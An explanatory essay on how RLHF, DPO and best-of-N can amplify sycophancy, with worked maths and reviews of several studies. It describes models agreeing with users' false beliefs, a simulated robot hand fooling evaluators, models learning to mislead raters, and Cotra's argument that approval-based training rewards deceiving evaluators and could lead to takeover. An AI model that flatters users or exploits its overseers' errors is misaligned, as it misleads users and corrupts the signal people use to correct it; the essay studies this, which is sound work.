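# Better reward models or better oversight: why preference-based training rewards pleasing the evaluator

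## How preference-based training works and where pleasing the evaluator can enter

Preference-based training rewards an AI model for giving answers that evaluators prefer. Developers apply it to a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to continue text taken largely from the internet. A pretrained model can produce careful or careless answers, and pretraining does little to favour the careful ones. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to any given request, but most people can pick the better of two answers, or at least the one that looks better. Preference-based training turns those picks into a score and adjusts the model to raise it.

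The best-known form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error so that outputs with a high numerical reward become more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) popularised the current approach, using simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models.

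The evaluators may be paid annotators, users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or other models. In each case, training measures their approval, and people approve of answers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. One possible result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Training contains an incentive to please wherever it gives a higher reward to an answer evaluators like than to a better answer. This incentive is a property of the reward signal and doesn't imply that the model intends to please. Researchers disagree about where the incentive comes from, and so about which part of the process to fix.

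### One prompt, from sample to update

In an invented example, a user writes that 15 per cent of 240 is 38 (it is 36) and asks for a sentence stating that figure in a report. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer. It generates several answers to this prompt. One corrects the error and uses 36 in the sentence, while another compliments the user and uses 38.

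An annotator then compares the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, with each pair in a ranking counted as one comparison. An annotator who checks the arithmetic will probably choose the correction. One who skips the check, or who thinks the user wanted a sentence rather than a lecture, may choose the agreeable answer. The record includes the annotator's choice but not the reason for it.

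Asking people about every answer the policy produces in training would cost far too much, so developers fit a reward model to the choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, which says that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

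Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other. If the reward model scores the agreeable answer B one point above the correction A, the formula predicts that annotators choose B about 73 per cent of the time. Fitting starts from the annotators' recorded choices over thousands of prompts and adjusts the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible.

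Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten. This assumption accounts for lapses of attention but not for a bias that most raters share, because a consistent bias and a genuine preference produce the same pattern in the data.

Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

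$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To calculate it, one takes the answers the new policy produces, works out how many times likelier each has become, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this change. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety, keep text coherent, and hold the policy near the kinds of answer for which the reward model was trained on human judgements.

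The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model corrects the sum 80 per cent of the time and agrees 20 per cent of the time, and the agreeable answer scores one point higher. With β at 2, agreement rises to about 29 per cent. With β at 0.5 it reaches 65 per cent, and with β at 0.1 it passes 99.9 per cent. A lower β means more optimisation pressure. The penalty limits how far the policy moves toward high-reward answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

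### Selecting without training, and training without a reward model

Best-of-N applies the same pressure without changing the model. The developer draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In the running example, the agreeable answer wins whenever it is in the batch, which happens in 59 per cent of batches of four and 97 per cent of batches of sixteen. Researchers like the method because it is easy to run and they can increase the pressure in a controlled way by raising N.

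Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes in another direction and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, the reward equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the trained policy makes an answer than the starting model did. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the common term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the policy, the starting model and the recorded pairs:

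$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, π the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, and σ the function that turns a score difference into a probability. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Including the starting model in the formula implicitly enforces the KL constraint (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

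DPO matters to the argument because it has no separate scoring model for the policy to exploit. The annotator's choice of 38 over 36 still enters the loss directly, so the policy can learn a preference for agreement from the comparisons.

### Three rewards and two gaps

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward is the score an answer deserves by the standard the developer cares about, such as correctness. In their account, establishing it typically takes expert evaluators with no time limit, and often several of them. The human reward is the score evaluators give, usually working alone and in a hurry. The learned reward is the reward model's score, a cheaper substitute for the human reward that inherits its weaknesses.

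This leaves room for two distinct failures. The approval gap lies between the true and the human reward, as when the annotator approves of 38. The fidelity gap lies between the human and the learned reward, as when the reward model gives a high score to something annotators would reject. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words, though no annotator asked for this, because an accident of the reward model's training gave those words a high score.

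In principle, a developer can find the fidelity gap by showing the policy's new answers to fresh evaluators under the original conditions. If they dislike answers that the reward model scored highly, the reward model is wrong. The same check cannot find the approval gap, because the fresh evaluators will probably make the same mistakes as the original ones. Ziegler and colleagues met this problem early, when their summarising models copied whole sentences from the source and annotators preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but the team also suspected that some annotators used it as a quick sign of accuracy. They called it "perilous" to test a model with the workforce that trained it, because success shows that the model fits the human reward well, but not whether that reward captures what anyone cares about.

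Talk of "reward-model quality" conflates the two gaps. The usual test measures fidelity, by counting how often a reward model predicts evaluators' choices on pairs held back from training. A reward model could score perfectly on this test and still give 38 the higher score. Technical terms add to the confusion. Rafailov and colleagues use "ground-truth reward function" for the hidden score that generates the human preferences in their setup, which is the human reward. So the advice to build a better reward model can mean copying evaluators more exactly, or it can mean scoring answers closer to the truth than the evaluators do. Scoring closer to the truth requires information that the comparisons lack, such as a worked solution or a more careful judge's verdict, and a developer who adds that information has already changed the oversight.

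### What a developer can change around the reward model

The standard early example of an approval gap is a simulated robot hand. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Evaluators approved, and a reward model with perfect fidelity would have rewarded this too. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth. The post gives no measured comparison, but the anecdote shows that changing what evaluators see can remove an incentive to please them.

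Oversight includes who the evaluators are as well as what they see. The InstructGPT contractors mostly judged answers to prompts written by OpenAI's customers, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that a contractor's guess at what a customer wanted may be wrong. Users know their own purposes better than contractors do, but they are also the people an agreeable answer flatters.

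The instructions given to evaluators also matter, sometimes more than anyone planned. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than artificial ones computed from the task's official reward, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. InstructGPT's contractors were told to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team "really" cared about. In the arithmetic example, those two instructions could easily select different answers.

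The timing of feedback also matters. In the Atari game Pong, Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model fitted only to comparisons from the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar in one of their summarising tasks, where annotators preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback 71 per cent of the time. Both results concern the fidelity gap, because fresh comparisons train the reward model on the answers the policy now gives. Delaying the judgement until the user has acted on an answer is relevant to the approval gap instead.

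Finally, the developer decides how to combine the signals and how much weight to give each. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, lists several things its rewards take into account, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity to the company's published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. Even if each of those reward models reproduced its own source exactly, the weighted sum could still favour 38 if liking had enough weight.

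### Where the fault might lie

One view is that the problem comes from reward learning that is too noisy or too narrow. Lambert relays a list of errors from John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the reinforcement-learning algorithm most used in RLHF. The reward model may be unable to represent the preferences, it may overfit the comparisons it has seen, or the policy may be trained too hard against it. The corresponding remedies are more and cleaner data, larger reward models, and a stronger KL penalty. OpenAI similarly says that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, although "more comprehensive" implies more than copying one group of evaluators.

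There is good evidence that optimising hard against a reward model that copies its judge imperfectly does real damage. Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large reward model played the human judge and labelled the comparisons, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to its labels. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept climbing while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. This happened with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, though the fall came later when the fitted model was larger. But the large model was right by definition, so the experiment had no gap between what the judge approved of and what was good. We therefore can't use it to work out how much of the pleasing in real assistants comes from reward models that copy people badly and how much from reward models that copy them well. Lambert calls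 reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", which is consistent with both sources.

The rival view is that the fault lies in using approval as the training target. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) that human judgement has systematic errors, and that wherever evaluators are wrong and the model has better information, the answer they expect earns more reward than the honest one. She imagines the Catholic Church of the 1400s training a model that has worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun. Training that rewards approval will favour a policy that finds and exploits such cases, which she calls playing the training game. More thoughtful evaluators make these cases rarer, but the policy still gains from the errors that remain. An honest policy can earn as much reward only if the training data contain no case in which a model could tell that deceiving the evaluator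 would earn more.

Cotra's larger conclusion, that such training probably leads to an AI takeover, rests on three assumptions: companies race ahead, this kind of training scales to very powerful systems, and safety efforts stay basic. She adopts the first and last to simplify the discussion and does not claim they are true. The narrower point about approval needs much weaker assumptions. A policy can drift toward answers that exploit evaluators' errors without understanding its own training, provided the errors are regular enough to affect the reward. How far it drifts has to be measured. Some people have argued to Cotra that honesty is a simpler strategy and that training might settle on it even if it earns somewhat less reward. She finds their arguments unconvincing, though neither side has an experiment that decides the question. She does not dismiss every change in oversight, but she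 sets aside methods that would let human supervision reliably keep pace with the model because nobody had yet shown them to work.

Casper and colleagues group the known problems with RLHF by whether they arise from human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or training the reward model and policy together. They mark each problem as tractable or fundamental, where "fundamental" means that a full solution would no longer count as RLHF. Careless mistakes by annotators are tractable, while the difficulty of judging hard tasks and the fact that people can be misled are fundamental. They mark four of the five reward-model problems as fundamental, including the tendency to generalise badly even from correct labels, compared with four of the ten feedback problems. A policy trained on perfectly correct rewards can still behave badly in situations unlike its training. Casper and colleagues say that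 RLHF has not cured sycophancy and sometimes amplifies it, and that it remains unclear how far RLHF causes it.

This classification is useful, but it does not settle the choice between better reward models and better oversight. The approval gap appears in it twice, under feedback, because people can be misled, and under the reward model, because it learns approval instead of benefit. The paper calls the line between tractable and fundamental problems "soft", and its robot hand example fits both categories. The hand illustrates missing information, which the paper counts as tractable, but it also misled its evaluators, a problem the paper counts as fundamental. Adding white lines to the scene gave evaluators the depth information they lacked. It is much less obvious what to add when they need to judge whether a long argument is sound.

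## What follows when the reward model copies its raters perfectly

Raters are the evaluators whose comparisons train the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores every answer exactly as their choices imply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training can still make the language model agree more with false beliefs, and that in some cases the increase is larger because the reward model copies its raters exactly.

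The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false, such as that 15 per cent of 240 is 38. For each answer y, let A(y) equal 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. A policy's sycophancy is its average A over these prompts. This measure excludes agreement with users who are right and mistakes on prompts that express no belief.

### How the reward reshapes the policy

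The objective is still average reward minus the KL penalty. It is easier here to work with the pressure k = 1/β, so that a larger number means harder training. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for this pressure, which is the reverse of the usual convention.) In this notation, the best policy is

$$\pi_k(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{k r}\right]$$

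where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ means the average over the starting model's answers. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms, solve for r(y) and put the result back into the objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals

$$\frac{1}{k}\log Z - \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is zero when π matches $\pi_k$ and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when they match.

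The new rate of agreement is the average of A under $\pi_k$, which equals the starting model's average of $A e^{kr}$ divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A e^{kr}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{kr}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A, e^{kr})}{Z}$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, agreement rises if and only if, among the answers the starting model already gives, agreement tends to be higher when $e^{kr}$ is higher. This relationship is exact, and it also holds for any other bounded trait that can be scored, such as flattery.

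Because A is either 0 or 1, the expression simplifies. Let p be the starting rate of agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{kr}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The sign depends only on whether $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. The size also depends on p through the factor p(1−p), which is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user.

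### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. The starting policy endorses 38 in 30 per cent of its answers. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60 per cent of the time. All answers of the same kind earn the same reward.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60:40 split implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Each unit of pressure therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At pressure 1 they reach 0.64, so the policy agrees 39 per cent of the time. At pressure 5 they reach 3.25 and the policy agrees 76 per cent of the time, while the raters choose agreement only 60 per cent of the time.

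A less faithful reward model, which has learned only a 55 per cent preference for agreement, has a reward gap of about 0.201. At pressure 5, the policy trained on it agrees 54 per cent of the time, which is a better result than the more accurate copy of the raters gives.

That isn't an argument for sloppy reward models. If raters choose the correction in 60 per cent of mixed pairs, the faithful model does better:

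| What raters prefer, and what the reward model learned | Agreement at pressure 1 | Agreement at pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement 60%, learned as 60% | 39% | 76% |
| Agreement 60%, learned as 55% | 34% | 54% |
| Correction 60%, learned as 60% | 22% | 5% |
| Correction 60%, learned as 55% | 26% | 14% |

Halving every reward gap has the same effect as halving the pressure, so the less faithful model shifts the policy less in both directions. Whether fidelity helps overall depends on how many prompts fall on each side. If the two sides are equally common, agreement at pressure 5 averages 41 per cent with the faithful model and 34 per cent with the less faithful one, up from a starting rate of 30 per cent.

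### Gentle and hard optimisation

When k is small, $e^{kr}$ is close to 1 + kr, and the change in agreement is approximately k times the covariance between A and the reward itself. With A equal to 0 or 1, this is

$$k \, p(1-p) \times (\text{mean reward of agreeing answers} - \text{mean reward of corrections})$$

So under gentle training a developer needs only the two average scores to know which way the policy will move on a prompt. In the worked example, the approximation gives a rise of 8.5 percentage points at pressure 1, compared with a true rise of 9.1. Shapira and colleagues prove a version for sets of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward, averaged over the set, is positive, average agreement rises over some range of pressure above zero.

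The direction in which training shifts agreement can reverse as pressure increases, because $e^{kr}$ gives more and more weight to the few highest-scoring answers. An appendix to the paper constructs such a case. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. Agreeing answers then score much higher on average, at 1 compared with 0.03 for corrections. Starting from 30 per cent, agreement rises to 49 per cent at pressure 1, then falls to 39 per cent at pressure 2 and 9 per cent at pressure 3, by which point the rare excellent correction dominates. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can also raise agreement on a prompt where corrections score better on average, and a developer who compared only the averages would miss this.

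Best-of-N has a similar formula with ranks in place of exponentials. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win a batch, the other N−1 answers must all score no higher, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Since y could occupy any of the N places, selection multiplies its probability by $N U(y)^{N-1}$, and the change in agreement is

$$N \, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\left(A, U^{N-1}\right)$$

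The proof assumes that no two answers tie for the top score. The worked example has many ties, but breaking them at random within each kind of answer satisfies the assumption. Best-of-N then picks an agreeing answer from every batch that contains one, which is 76 per cent of batches of four. The less faithful reward model gives the same 76 per cent, because a 55 per cent preference ranks the answers in the same order as a 60 per cent one. An error that shrinks the reward gaps without reordering the answers makes no difference to best-of-N.

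### Which preferences tilt the reward

Optimisation can enlarge a tilt in the reward, but the tilt has to come from somewhere, and with a perfect copy it can only come from the comparisons. Two agreeing answers compared with each other reveal nothing about agreement versus correction. The information is in the mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. For every mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, and then average over the pairs that the starting model would produce:

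$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the data are unlimited, the best-fitting reward reproduces the raters' choice probabilities for every pair. The score difference within each pair then equals its log-odds, so the mean reward gap, which is the average of these differences, equals B. Under gentle training, the sign of B therefore determines whether agreement rises.

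A positive B is a preference for whatever the user believes, whichever side of a dispute that is. Raters could favour agreement with a user who thinks a policy worked and with one who thinks it failed, so a dataset that balances the two sides of an issue can still teach a reward model that agreement is good. The paper suggests that raters may like answers that feel supportive, or may share the user's mistake. It conjectures that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

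B can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, while the rest are so fawning that raters find them absurd, and win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of mixed pairs overall. But the absurd ones contribute log-odds of −4.6 each, against +0.4 for each of the others, so B is about −0.09.

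This exception offers limited comfort, because in the example agreement falls only while the pressure stays below about 0.1. Past that point, training has mostly removed the absurd answers and shifts probability to the ordinary agreeable ones. By pressure 1, the policy agrees 37 per cent of the time, up from 30. The majority preference therefore predicts the effect of harder training well enough here, but not that of gentle training.

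A second complication is that real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper gives a counterexample with two agreeing answers and two corrections, in which the raters' preferences run in a circle. They usually prefer the second agreeing answer to one correction, that correction to the other correction, and the other correction to the second agreeing answer. No single set of scores can reproduce these preferences. B is 0.316, which points towards agreement, but the best-fitting reward scores agreeing answers 0.066 lower than corrections on average.

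Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result that tolerates some misfit. Let ε be the average error, over mixed pairs, in the probabilities that the reward model implies, and suppose all the real and implied probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. Then

$$\text{mean reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With δ at 0.1 and B at 0.405, as in the worked example, the reward must favour agreement if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. With a larger error, the reward may still favour agreement, but the comparisons no longer guarantee that it will.

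### Why removing the reward model does not remove the tilt

DPO has no separate reward model, but it learns from the same comparisons. With unlimited data its loss is lowest when the probability it implies for each pair matches the raters' actual split. In the worked example, that means

$$\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}\right) = 0.6$$

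for any agreeing answer a and correction c. Undoing σ turns the right-hand side into ln 1.5. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(c)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} \times 1.5^{\,k}$$

which is the same multiplication of the odds as before. DPO also ends at 39 per cent agreement at pressure 1 and 76 per cent at pressure 5. The example is no accident, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the same holds for any reward compatible with Bradley-Terry.

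The equivalence between RLHF and DPO holds only in the ideal case. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how the two methods differ outside it. If the reward model is too limited to represent the scores behind the raters' choices, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. This is a practical concern, since they note that InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion. If the policy is too limited instead, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. RLHF can also need far fewer comparisons when only a few of an answer's many features affect its score.

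In these results, a method does "well" if it scores high by the raters' own standard, after subtracting the KL penalty. On a prompt where raters favour agreement, the method that does better may be the more sycophantic one. Choosing between DPO and RLHF affects how efficiently a model learns the human reward, but does not correct that reward where it is wrong.

### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

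Shapira and colleagues also derive a fix. They require that the trained policy agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model did. To change as little else as possible, they choose the policy that meets this condition and is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. Subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each agreeing answer yields this policy.

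The size of the penalty follows from the odds. Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $e^{-k\lambda}$, so the odds of agreement after training become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0} \times e^{-k\lambda}$$

Setting this equal to the starting odds, p/(1−p), gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

or zero if $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, since agreement then doesn't rise in the first place. To see why nothing closer exists, split the KL divergence into a part for the overall share of agreeing answers and a part for the relative probabilities within each kind. The penalty scales all agreeing answers by one factor, so the relative probabilities within each kind stay as ordinary training left them, and only the share moves, just far enough to meet the condition.

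In the worked example, the penalty λ is 0.405 at every pressure, which cancels the reward gap and holds agreement at 30 per cent. The less faithful reward model needs a penalty of only 0.201. When scores vary within each kind of response, the right penalty changes with the pressure. In the example with a rare excellent correction, it is 0.83 at pressure 1, 0.19 at pressure 2, and zero at pressure 3. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This penalty controls only average agreement, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

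The condition allows a model that began by endorsing false beliefs 30 per cent of the time to keep doing so. A developer can impose a larger penalty. Doubling it in the example reduces agreement to about 5 per cent at pressure 5, but the resulting policy is no longer the closest one that meets the original condition.

The penalty works only if the developer can detect, during training, that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. Suppose a developer mistakenly applies the doubled penalty when the user is right. If the starting model agrees with this user 90 per cent of the time and raters again favour agreement by 60 to 40, the policy at pressure 5 would agree only 54 per cent of the time.

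Endorsement can be hard to detect as well. The paper suggests using another language model as judge, training a small classifier, or reading the signal from the policy's internal activations, and it warns that an answer can endorse a belief through framing alone. Optimisation makes the answers that the detector misses more common. Suppose it misses one agreeing answer in five because the endorsement is soft. With the penalty at 0.405 and the pressure at 5, those answers grow from 6 to 33 per cent of the policy's output, and total agreement rises to 50 per cent, even though the penalty works perfectly on every answer the detector catches.

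Applying the penalty changes the oversight as well as the reward model's score, because the label that marks a belief as false has to come from outside the raters' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty is minimal but do not train a model with it.

### How far the result carries

The theorems about training assume a reward model with unlimited data and no limit on the functions it can represent, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions. The paper acknowledges that finite data, limited models and over-optimisation of the learned reward could change the predicted effects. It also reports tests of the prediction on public reward models and with best-of-N, but the identities alone don't give the size of B for real raters or the effective pressure in a real training run.

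The starting policy matters just as much. With pressure 5 and a 60 per cent rater preference, a policy that initially endorses the false belief in 0.1 per cent of its answers ends up endorsing it in less than 1 per cent. A start of 1 per cent ends at 7 per cent, and a start of 30 per cent, as we saw, ends at 76 per cent. A model that is confident of the facts before preference training is therefore considerably protected against biased raters, though very strong pressure can still overcome that protection unless the starting probability of endorsing the false belief is exactly zero.

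Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, derive the same two-answer formula but object that the trained policy does not reproduce the raters' split even when the reward model is perfect, because the KL penalty carries over the starting model's biases. In tests on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, the starting model usually gave one of two sampled answers nearly all of their combined probability. This imbalance doesn't show how often such models agree with users before preference training. Xiao and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from differences in length, and the rate of agreement combines many answers of different lengths.

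Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. With one agreeing answer and one correction, the policy would then agree 60 per cent of the time, as often as the raters do. A developer may want this for questions of taste, but for a factual question such as 15 per cent of 240, it doubles the starting rate of error. Rafailov and colleagues note in passing that a model should learn about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it half of the time.

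Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from what raters prefer, and that reward modelling is not at fault. They are right that this is possible, because biased comparisons are enough to make agreement rise with no error anywhere else in the pipeline. But their analysis can't establish that the sycophancy of real assistants arises this way, because it assumes there is no reward-model error and so could hardly have found the fault there. The paper's own counterexample also weakens the broader claim. Exchanging the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" in the circular preferences makes the raters' log-odds favour correction while the best-fitting reward favours agreement, which would be a failure of reward modelling. The theorems don't show how common such cases are.

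The conclusion holds more firmly against one popular remedy, collecting more comparisons of the same sort. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain why averaging over more labels removes only errors that are independent and centred on the right answer. If raters choose agreement 60 per cent of the time, a larger sample only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. They are concerned with a different source of bias, the strain of annotation work, and have not yet tested whether it shifts preferences. Still, their hypothesis is a reminder that a preference distribution can vary with how raters work and what they have just read, and a developer can change both.

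A reward model that perfectly fits raters' choices also doesn't guarantee a policy that serves the raters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs cases in which RLHF, held within a set KL distance of the starting model, produces a policy that serves raters' interests far worse than another policy within the same distance. In these cases, the starting model gives almost no probability to one of three options, so RLHF can only shift probability between the other two, whose scores misrepresent their value.

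Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or other models to avoid inheriting human biases. According to the algebra, changing the evaluator helps only if the new one has a smaller B. A model judge that picks the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of mixed pairs produces the same 76 per cent agreement at pressure 5.

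## What people and reward models prefer between fixed answers

The algebra shows how raters' preference for agreement can reach a policy through a perfect reward model, but not how strong that preference is. Researchers can measure it without training a policy, by fixing the answers in advance and having people compare them or a reward model score them. Using the same answers for both can show whether people already favour the agreeable answer or the reward model adds that preference. Few studies have done this, so most of the evidence covers either people or reward models, but not both.

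### What recorded comparisons reward

An early attempt started from comparisons that people had already made. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and looked for what the preferred answers had in common. They asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on a list of features, such as which was more truthful, which was funnier, and which agreed better with beliefs the user had stated or implied. Each feature then had the value +1, 0 or −1 for that pair, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from them:

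$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the value of feature i, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and σ turns a score difference into a probability, as before. This is in effect the Bradley-Terry formula, with the score difference calculated from named features. The fitting method kept each weight near zero unless the data indicated otherwise, and did not favour positive or negative weights.

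The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices in a held-out set of 1,000, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72 per cent). No single feature moved an answer's probability of winning more than about 6 percentage points from 50 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

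Optimisation compounds even a six-point preference for agreement. A 56:44 split multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.27 for each unit of pressure, which would take the policy in the earlier worked example from 30 per cent agreement to 59 per cent at pressure 5. This calculation doesn't carry over directly to false beliefs, because the regression estimates the value of agreement between two equally truthful answers, and an answer that endorses a false belief also loses whatever value raters place on truthfulness. The regression therefore shows that raters in this dataset reward agreement itself, but it doesn't give the log-odds B for prompts where the user is wrong.

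There are other reasons not to rely on the exact ranking. The agreement effect combines two features, one for stated beliefs and one for implied beliefs, because their weights couldn't be estimated reliably from the data separately. Every other effect comes from a single feature. GPT-4 supplied the labels, although labels from Claude 2 gave similar results. A quality missing from the list could also explain part of the effect. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one feature at a time and refitting, and the broad pattern remained.

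### Polished falsehoods against corrections

To test the choice directly, the same team then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks what the assistant thinks. In one prompt, the user believes the sun is yellow when viewed from space. A sycophantic answer agrees and claims that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white. A full correction explains how the atmosphere scatters blue light. A bare correction says only that the claim doesn't seem right.

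They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, assigned to each being true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95 per cent of misconceptions. It usually scored the full correction above the sycophantic answer, but at the hardest level it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

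For the human test, five crowd-workers compared the sycophantic answer with the full correction for each misconception, which gave 1,330 judgements. The workers were asked only which answer was better and were told not to check facts elsewhere. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper plots their rates by difficulty but doesn't print the values, so they can't be compared exactly with the reward model's 45 per cent.

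The comparison favoured the sycophantic answers. To write them, the team told a model to deceive its readers subtly, generated 4,096 attempts at each answer, and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The design makes sense for their purpose, which was to imitate the answers a very capable sycophantic model might give. But it measures how well judges resist a polished falsehood, and probably overstates how often they would choose agreement between two ordinary answers. The 95 per cent figure is even harder to interpret because the losing answer contains no explanation, so a judge who knew nothing of the subject but cared about informativeness might choose the same way.

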